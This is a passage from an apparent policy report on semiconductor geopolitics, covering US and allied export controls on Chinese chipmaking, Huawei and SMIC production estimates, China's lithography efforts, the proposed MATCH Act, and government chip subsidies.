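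AI hardware would suffer far more than the 62 per cent average, because Nvidia depends on TSMC for both chips and packaging and could not quickly switch to another foundry. Data centres could keep using the accelerators they already had, but new ones would become very scarce. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. Factories that survived but had stood idle could need months to resume exports. Replacing destroyed factories would take years, and every country trying to do so would order from the same few toolmakers.

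## Have export controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

Export controls have almost certainly reduced the number and quality of the AI chips China can make. They have also given Chinese suppliers customers who used to buy abroad, which may strengthen the country's chip industry in the long run. So far, the reduction is much easier to see.

### The controls since 2018

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
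| 2018 | United States | Starts pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China; ASML has never sold one there |
| 2019 | United States | Requires American companies to get a licence before selling to Huawei |
| 2020 | United States | Extends the Huawei rule to foreign factories that use American technology, so Huawei loses TSMC |
| October 2022 | United States | Bans sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 and restricts equipment for advanced chipmaking |
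| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands | Require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, including some immersion DUV machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| December 2025 | United States | Announces that it will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries |

The 2020 rule was extraterritorial because it applied to sales by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Huawei designs its own phone chips and AI accelerators, but it had relied on TSMC to make the best ones.

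American policy has loosened as well as tightened. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the system. The decision to allow H200 sales to China loosened policy further. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the gap between Nvidia's best GPU and the best one China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

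The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.

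"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it 54,000 units. About 222 B300s, or roughly three racks of 72, reach the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the other main changes. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced AI chips, though many American-owned users are exempt. Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally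 withdraws most of the January 2025 system.

### SMIC without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on its newest process, N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of the Kirin 9030 and finds that its transistors are packed about as densely as those in a chip made on N6, a process TSMC introduced in 2020.

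SMIC uses extra steps to make features closer together than a DUV machine could print in one exposure. To make the thin fins of silicon that carry current through each transistor, it appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart, then use the edges of each line as a template for finer lines. It does this twice, so each printed line becomes four and the fins end up 32 nanometres apart. The extra rounds of deposition and etching raise costs and lower yield.

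Some of N+3's wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest process, though STEEL Team and colleagues warn that this measurement is cherry-picked. Efficiency is a better guide. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 per cent more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than the manufacturing process.

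There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre processes produce substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerator, takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. A long cycle probably also slows learning, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change worked.

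Huawei seems to have designed around poor yields. Epoch AI reports that its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. If defects fall on a wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a number chosen only for illustration, the larger die has a yield of 26 per cent and the smaller one 45 per cent. SMIC would get 70 per cent more usable silicon from the same wafer, but each accelerator would contain less of it.

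Capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis made what it called a conservative forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. TSMC's target for its 3-nanometre process alone is 165,000.

### Accelerators and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU that began shipping in 2022, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

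These figures use peak speeds, so they probably overstate Huawei's real position, because its software is less mature. However, Huawei connects 384 accelerators into one system, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip. Huawei's chips may also be competitively priced for some work. If the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

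Memory limits Huawei's production more than logic chips do. Epoch AI worked out how many accelerators each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Accelerator | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled before the controls, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
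| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's accelerators need foreign HBM, and only 16 per cent use HBM made in China. Earlier production relied on foreign logic chips too. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis estimates, reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made despite the controls. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 was therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make, and some of the growth since then has gone into replacing those dies.

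Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as China can make for Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte in 2028. Together, these gaps mean that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power if it used only Chinese HBM. If it also used smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply, that figure would rise to 11 per cent.

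McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, forecasting on his middle assumptions that Huawei's output would be under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts take chip performance from the two companies' published plans, which change. McGuire expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due in late 2027. In September 2026 Huawei moved one version of it, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times. CXMT has also begun mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, but neither advance comes close to closing a 25-fold gap.

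### Chinese DUV machines

Chinese chipmakers still buy many foreign DUV machines. China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. But in July, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, Reuters) reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had started making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

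Two Shanghai state investors set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. According to Potkin's source, it has absorbed teams from SMEE, China's long-established lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei. Merging rival teams gives up the benefits of parallel research, but that matters less here than it did for early EUV because ASML and Nikon have already shown which approach works.

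*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and persuades chipmakers to try their products. SMIC and Huawei are both testing the machine that Yuliangsheng helped develop. This kind of testing used to be hard to get, because a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven tool.

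The machine contains lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came from older ASML machines or through intermediaries. If so, Chinese companies will struggle to make 20 machines a year, let alone 130, until they can make the lenses themselves. Potkin's source also said the Aishengna machine needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's.

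### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine. *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (Potkin, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed it early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

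The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. It used parts from old ASML machines, along with restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took lithography machines apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each person's desk. The optics were the main weakness, because the team could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

Potkin's sources were anonymous, and the Chinese government did not comment. But in October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese.

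Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that this light source produces 15 watts. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, so if speed is proportional to power, 15 watts would print seven or eight an hour. ASML's supplier Cymer had a similar power level six years before EUV chips went on sale, and it had Zeiss mirrors and TSMC's engineers to work with. The secret project in Shenzhen may have a stronger source.

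Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless.

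The experts' forecast and the 2030 estimate could both be right, because a machine can make a working chip years before it can process thousands of wafers a week at a reasonable cost. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes 13 years before chips made with EUV appeared in phones. China will probably be faster because it knows that EUV works and how ASML did it, but its engineers can't use the same suppliers.

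### Evidence from comparisons

SMIC was already behind TSMC before the controls began. China's distance from the frontier therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls worked, and a good test needs a comparison.

In 2020 Huawei was among TSMC's first customers for 5-nanometre chips, alongside Apple. It lost access that year and did not produce its own flagship phone chips again until 2023, with SMIC as the manufacturer. Its newest phone chip uses SMIC's N+3 process, which an analyst at TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, judges to be substantially less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei is therefore using a less advanced process than it did in 2020, while Apple has moved on to 3 nanometres. This is hard to explain without the export controls.

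STEEL Team and colleagues also compare SMIC, which faces controls, with TSMC, which can buy any tool. The comparison shows how SMIC copes without EUV, but it can't isolate the effect of the controls, because TSMC also has decades more experience with advanced chips.

Economists have better data on American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American companies. The affected suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell relative to the other companies. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of finding replacements at home or in friendly countries.

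These results cover many industries, and the $130 billion measures what investors expected to lose. The results may not apply to AI chips in 2026. Nvidia can currently sell everything TSMC makes for it, so a GPU it can't sell in China goes to someone else, and the controls probably take little money away from its research. That could change if supply caught up with demand.

Evidence on Chinese companies' research is weaker. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. More separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms. This is consistent with companies spending effort on reinventing things they used to buy. But the study measures separation from any cause, and its data predate the 2022 controls.

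Sales figures show that some suppliers in other countries have kept a large Chinese business. Samsung memory, for example, was in some of the Huawei phones that STEEL Team and colleagues examined. The figures don't show whether these suppliers gained from backfilling, which means taking sales that American companies had to give up. A study would have to compare them with similar suppliers whose American rivals faced no controls.

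### Years behind, or building an industry?

McGuire argues that the controls are working and should stay. He thinks computing power is the one part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead. He calculates that three million H200 chips would have given China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Potkin's sources inside the Chinese programme also said the controls had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. These sources are more persuasive than American supporters of the policy because they had less reason to overstate its success.

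The opposing argument is that the controls created a protected market. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 per cent of it from China (Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). In the previous quarter its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and it was raising prices, which James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes partly to sanctions. More orders should also lower SMIC's costs through learning by doing.

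SMIC's revenue is weak evidence of technical progress, because most of it comes from older kinds of chips and the AI boom has raised sales at foundries everywhere. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2018. Some of the industry's protection from foreign competition comes from China's own government, which has refused imports of certain Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, even though the US government had decided to allow sales of the H200.

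Both arguments can be right, because controls reduce China's supply of computing power immediately, while any boost to its own chipmaking comes later. Suppose that without controls China could obtain 100 units of new AI computing power this year, growing by 40 per cent a year. With controls it gets only 25, but extra money and customers for Chinese chipmakers raise growth to 60 per cent. The annual supply would then take a little over ten years to reach the level it would have had without controls. If growth rose only to 45 per cent, it would take almost 40 years. Someone who expects the next five years of AI to be decisive could support the controls in either case. The growth rate matters more for judging how the controls would affect the chip industry of the 2040s.

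Nobody yet knows whether export controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking, but some measurements would help. One is how much computing power China produces each year from its own dies and HBM, excluding stockpiled and smuggled parts. If that total grows much faster than world output for several years, the argument that the controls have helped China build its own chip industry becomes stronger. Yield and cost per unit of computing power matter too, because subsidies can hide the fact that a factory produces mostly scrap.

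Chinese toolmakers' sales could help show whether export controls or other factors are leading Chinese factories to switch to domestic equipment. If the controls are responsible, the toolmakers should have gained more customers for types of equipment that foreign governments restricted than for types that Chinese factories can still import freely. Similar gains in both would point to subsidies and government pressure to buy Chinese. For lithography, the key measure is the number of production wafers SMIC runs through Chinese machines each month, since a chipmaker can accept a few machines for testing without ever relying on them.

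## Why do allies struggle to agree on export controls?

A country that stops selling chipmaking tools to China loses money at once, and it gains little security if another country sells similar tools instead. Allied governments may therefore want the same controls and still fail to adopt them. They may also disagree about how much trade to give up for security, and that disagreement is harder to resolve.

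### A game with two sellers

A simple game shows how backfilling, or taking the sales that another country gives up, undermines controls. Suppose two allies, A and B, both make etching tools, and each must decide whether to sell them to a rival. The invented numbers below combine each ally's profits with the value it puts on its security.

| | B sells | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 19, B gets 3 |
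| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 19 | A gets 12, B gets 12 |

If B sells, A gets 10 by selling and 3 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 19 by selling, because it takes B's customers, and 12 by stopping. Selling is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both sell and get 10 each, although each would get 12 if both stopped.

A country always gets 7 more from selling than from stopping, so a penalty above 7 for selling makes stopping the better choice. With a penalty of 8, a country gets 2 from selling and 3 from stopping if the other country sells, and 11 from selling and 12 from stopping if the other country stops.

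Facing this choice every year also helps governments cooperate. Suppose each country stops selling only as long as the other does. A country that cheats gains an extra 7 this year but loses 2 in every later year, because both countries go back to selling and get 10 each. Cheating leaves a country no better off if it values next year's result at 78 per cent or more of this year's. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a second year, that threshold rises to 88 per cent.

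The game assumes that both countries would rather stop together than sell together. If B valued stopping together at only 9, it would prefer that both kept selling, and a penalty would force it into an outcome it didn't want.

### When one refusal is enough

The payoffs change when each country holds a different chokepoint. Suppose A makes the only suitable lithography machines, B makes the only suitable etching tools, and an advanced chip factory needs both. If A refuses to sell, B can't replace A's machines, so the factory can't make advanced chips. A gets 12, the same as if both had stopped. B gets perhaps 14, because it can still sell tools for older kinds of chips. Either country would now stop alone rather than let both sell, but each would prefer that the other stop instead.

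The Dutch government can block sales of EUV machines on its own, but it needs Japan's cooperation to block sales of immersion DUV machines. Etching and deposition tools are even harder to control. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese versions are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Even if the allies agreed completely, Chinese toolmakers could still take the sales that allied companies gave up.

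No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML doesn't take sales from an American rival when it sells its machines to China. So in lithography, the United States is mostly asking the Netherlands and Japan to bear a cost that its own companies don't face.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the 2023 alignment

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It started work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members kept shared lists of goods that communist countries could not freely buy, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

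CoCom's veto could prevent backfilling only when governments followed the rules. CoCom had no treaty behind it, and each country policed its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making submarine propellers. CoCom's members also had an easier task than today's allies, since they saw the Soviet Union as a common enemy and traded little with it.

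CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. All 42 members must agree to any addition to its control lists, but each government decides for itself which sales to approve. Members tell one another about some of their refusals, but another member may still approve the same sale. Russia, unlike China, is a member and can block any addition, which has made the lists very hard to update since the invasion of Ukraine.

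In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Involving only three governments made agreement much easier, and these three countries are home to most of the leading toolmakers. But each government wrote its own rules and set its own dates. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. ASML's sales to China surged before the Dutch rules took effect. The allies also continued to let their companies service machines in Chinese factories. When the United States extended its own controls to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

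### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would replace this informal arrangement with a deadline and a penalty. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), applies to tools and components that no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include:

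- equipment, materials and software that already need a licence
- all immersion DUV machines, however imprecise
- tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through silicon, which HBM needs
- tools for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt.

Suppliers could not sell these tools to any factory in a country of concern, unless the factory already existed and still belonged to a company from outside those countries. Factories that make advanced chips, or that have links to companies such as SMIC and Huawei, would face tighter rules. They could not buy anything subject to American export law, and nobody could service their existing equipment, including through repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

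American officials would have 60 days to list the tools and factories, and would immediately start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls. By day 150 they would have to certify to Congress that every supplier country had adopted them, or name the ones that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After the deadline, they would have to impose American controls on exports from the countries they had named. They could lift the controls for a country that later complied, and the law would expire after five years.

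These controls would be extraterritorial, like the 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. The United States claims authority over some foreign products because their makers used American technology, and over others because they contain American parts. For most goods going to China, the second claim normally applies only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value. The bill would let officials apply it to goods with any amount of controlled American parts. A €60 million Dutch machine with one such part worth €100,000 could then need American permission. ASML could hardly ignore a refusal, since its American subsidiary Cymer makes its light sources. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible punishments.

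Later in April, Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a softer text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. Officials would refuse licences by default, whereas the original bill required them to refuse. They would also have to report on any further incentives that allies might need.

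The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported that five days later a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that contains a version of the MATCH Act (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). McGuire, who forecast Huawei's output, told them that this version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now.

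Neither house had voted on the defence bill by 9 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said Congress might not deal with it until 2027.

### The case for a deadline

Supporters of a firm deadline say that years of negotiation have left large gaps. *PRIMER* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, argues that a deadline will make allies act. It notes that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands and that these machines need constant servicing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

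The argument about servicing is the most persuasive. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are. ChinaTalk reports that servicing provides up to 25 per cent of a toolmaker's income. It also cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without foreign support.

That prediction may be too confident. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron employ Chinese engineers in China, who could stay and do the same work for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography machines, although a Beijing company makes lasers that might fit some of these machines. The effect would depend partly on how strictly the United States policed parts suppliers.

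John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. If he is right, the Netherlands would lose less by ending sales to China than the current value of those sales suggests. But ASML thinks the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the evidence on whether existing controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking can't settle that question.

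### Why the allies object

The Dutch government opposes the U.S. chip export control bill mainly because it thinks the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten also considers the bill unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state-media article based on Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

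Germany has its own commercial interest because Zeiss and TRUMPF supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies. The bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japan has particular reason to fear retaliation, since its supply of Chinese rare earths was disrupted during a territorial dispute in 2010.

Estimates of ASML's possible losses vary widely:

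| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Service revenue in China usually cited as at risk | $1 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Morningstar's estimate of threatened sales in China | €5 billion to €7 billion |
| Upper figure for total Chinese sales at risk | $9 billion |
| All ASML's sales to Chinese customers in 2025 | €9.52 billion, or about $10.3 billion |

The last figure comes from *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026) and was 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales. The company expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, so $9 billion is probably too high for a single year. Morningstar also thinks ASML could redirect most of the demand to other customers. In the game, a worldwide shortage of machines lowers the cost of stopping sales, so this is a relatively good time to ask. Lost servicing work would be harder to replace, because the installed machines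 would stay in China.

Chinese law could make it harder for allied companies to comply with American export controls. China issued regulations in April 2026 that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a state-media article. IO+ reports that companies may face heavy penalties in China if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to choose between violating American rules and violating Chinese ones.

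American policy on AI chips also makes the request harder to defend. The United States decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of older lithography machines. McGuire says the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. That would only partly address the inconsistency, because the H200 belongs to an earlier generation.

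ChinaTalk compares the bill with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. With little consultation, he ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because negotiations have gone on for years and the allies have accepted some extraterritorial controls on chips. It also thinks the pipeline mattered more to Europe than ASML's sales to China do. But the threatened penalty will only work if the allies believe the United States is willing to cut off a company whose machines American chipmakers need.

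### South Korea's factories in China

Chipmakers with factories in China can't move them, while a toolmaker that loses a Chinese customer can sell its next machine elsewhere. Two South Korean companies have such factories: Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories need American tools to stay competitive. In 2023 the United States gave them open-ended permission to import the tools. It withdrew that permission effective at the end of 2025, then approved supplies for 2026 only.

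*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK hynix was considering a $45 billion project in New York and hoped to pay for part of it by increasing production in Dalian. The increase required new American equipment, which the Commerce Department was reluctant to approve because the factory might expand or upgrade its technology. The department's concern is reasonable, but the United States was asking the same company to invest in America and to give up some of the income that would pay for the investment.

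The MATCH Act's exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would protect South Korea from the worst losses, but it would not cover new factories. A plant would also lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it, which would make it harder for SK hynix to sell its Dalian plant at a good price.

### Compensation, shared evidence and common licensing

Compensation, like a penalty, can make stopping sales the better choice for a country. Suppose A has already stopped selling and won't start again, so it gets 3 while B, which still sells, gets 19. If A pays B 8 to stop too, A ends up with 4 and B with 20, so both gain. A would not make this offer if it were free to sell again, because it could get 10 by doing so. The United States may be in A's position for some tools, since it has already restricted its own companies.

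Compensating ASML for lost servicing would be fairly cheap, at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Compensating it for all its lost Chinese sales would cost far more, and would overpay the company if it sold the machines elsewhere. A sensible scheme would cover only sales that a company could not replace, and its administrators would need to see the company's order books. But compensation would not address the objection that Washington was making Dutch policy, and it would be hard to compensate every European or Japanese company that China might retaliate against.

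Shared evidence would help allies resolve disputes about what is getting through the controls. Šefčovič says there is "no leakage" from Europe's controls, while the bill's sponsors say there are large gaps. Both could be right, because a legal sale of an unlisted machine is not leakage but may still help a Chinese factory make AI chips. If governments pooled records of where machines are, what they produce and who services them, they would notice violations sooner, which would make cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game. Ending all servicing would reduce this evidence, since service engineers are among the few outsiders who can see how a Chinese factory uses its machines.

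Under common licensing, governments would agree on one list of controlled items and one standard for approving sales. The mildest version is a rule against undercutting, which would require a government to consult any other government that has refused a sale before approving that sale itself. Wassenaar's requirements fall short of this. Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership, includes language on protecting technology but has no joint licensing system. The countries that make the relevant tools could adopt the rule among themselves, without the Russian consent that a change to Wassenaar would need.

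A veto like CoCom's would be stronger and would also bind the United States. If it covered AI chips as well as chipmaking tools, the Dutch government could block a sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, just as Washington could block a sale by ASML. This would address much of the complaint about unequal treatment, but the United States would have to give up control over its own exports, and it has shown little interest in that so far.

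## Can governments coordinate chip subsidies and supply security?

Subsidies are easier to introduce than export controls because companies welcome them, whereas they resist controls that reduce their sales. But subsidies are hard to coordinate because governments often use them to compete for the same factories. So far, agreements between governments on chips have produced some information sharing and many statements of intent. No chip-specific agreement between governments limits what each may spend or sets rules for who gets scarce parts in a shortage.

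### What governments are spending

| | Main programme | Compared with one year's local chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in factory grants from 2022, plus tax credits | about 20% |
| EU | €43 billion from EU and national budgets by 2030 | about 90% |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | about 140% |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won (about $23 billion), announced in 2025, plus tax credits | no comparable figure |
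| India | 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion) from 2021 | no comparable figure |
| China | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in the third national chip fund, from 2024 | about 26% |

The last column uses industry sales figures for 2024, which don't list South Korea or India separately and give one total for the Americas. Europe and Japan look generous partly because their chip markets are small.

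The totals are only roughly comparable. Much of the South Korean money is loans, which companies have to repay. The Chinese figure leaves out two earlier national funds totalling about 340 billion yuan and everything the provinces spend. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates for the two countries, 4 to 5 per cent of a year's GDP, are far higher than the table suggests.

The American figure is probably the most misleading, because the tax credit has no cap. TSMC won a $6.6 billion grant for a $65 billion project in Arizona. If all that spending qualified for the original 25 per cent credit, the credit would be worth about $16 billion, or two and a half times the grant. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent for projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

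Government support also varies widely relative to company revenue. In 2019 the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, found that governments had given 21 large chip companies more than $50 billion between 2014 and 2018. Support exceeded 30 per cent of revenue at SMIC and another Chinese group, Tsinghua Unigroup, far more than at Samsung, TSMC or Intel. Much of it came as investment in the companies' shares on below-market terms, which would not appear in a list of grants. The United States has since started buying shares too. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion of support that it had already awarded but not paid.

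### When a subsidy hurts other countries

A subsidy can change where a factory is built without increasing the number of factories. Suppose a company plans to build a $20 billion factory in country A. Building it in country B would cost $3 billion more, and each government values having the factory at $5 billion. If both governments can bid, B will offer up to $5 billion, which would leave the company $2 billion better off in B. A then has to pay the company about $2 billion to keep a factory it would have got without a subsidy, and the world gets no extra chips.

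An agreement not to bid would save A $2 billion. But B would gain nothing from signing it and might hope to win the next factory. This is one reason countries that already have chip factories tend to like subsidy limits more than countries that are trying to attract them.

The $3 billion cost difference may still be worth paying if A is Taiwan and B is the United States. A second location protects customers everywhere against losing the first, including those in countries that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the second location.

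Too many new factories can also hurt other countries. Suppose a wafer made on an older process costs $1,000, with $600 going to the building and machines and $400 to running costs. Once the factory exists, its owner keeps producing as long as the price stays above $400. In a glut, a company without subsidies could lose up to $600 a wafer for years, and would stop investing. Chip buyers benefit in the meantime but may end up with fewer suppliers. In December 2025 the US trade representative concluded that Chinese support for older kinds of chips was harming American commerce, and announced tariffs to begin in June 2027.

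There is little sign of a glut in AI accelerator components. When memory is scarce, a subsidised high-bandwidth memory line in South Korea lets American and Taiwanese companies finish more accelerators. If Goldberg and colleagues are right that foundries learn from production abroad, some of the knowledge gained from subsidised production also spreads to other countries. The same subsidy could help other countries in 2026 but hurt them in 2030 if demand falls, so it is hard to write a rule that separates good subsidies from bad ones in advance.

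### What the money has bought

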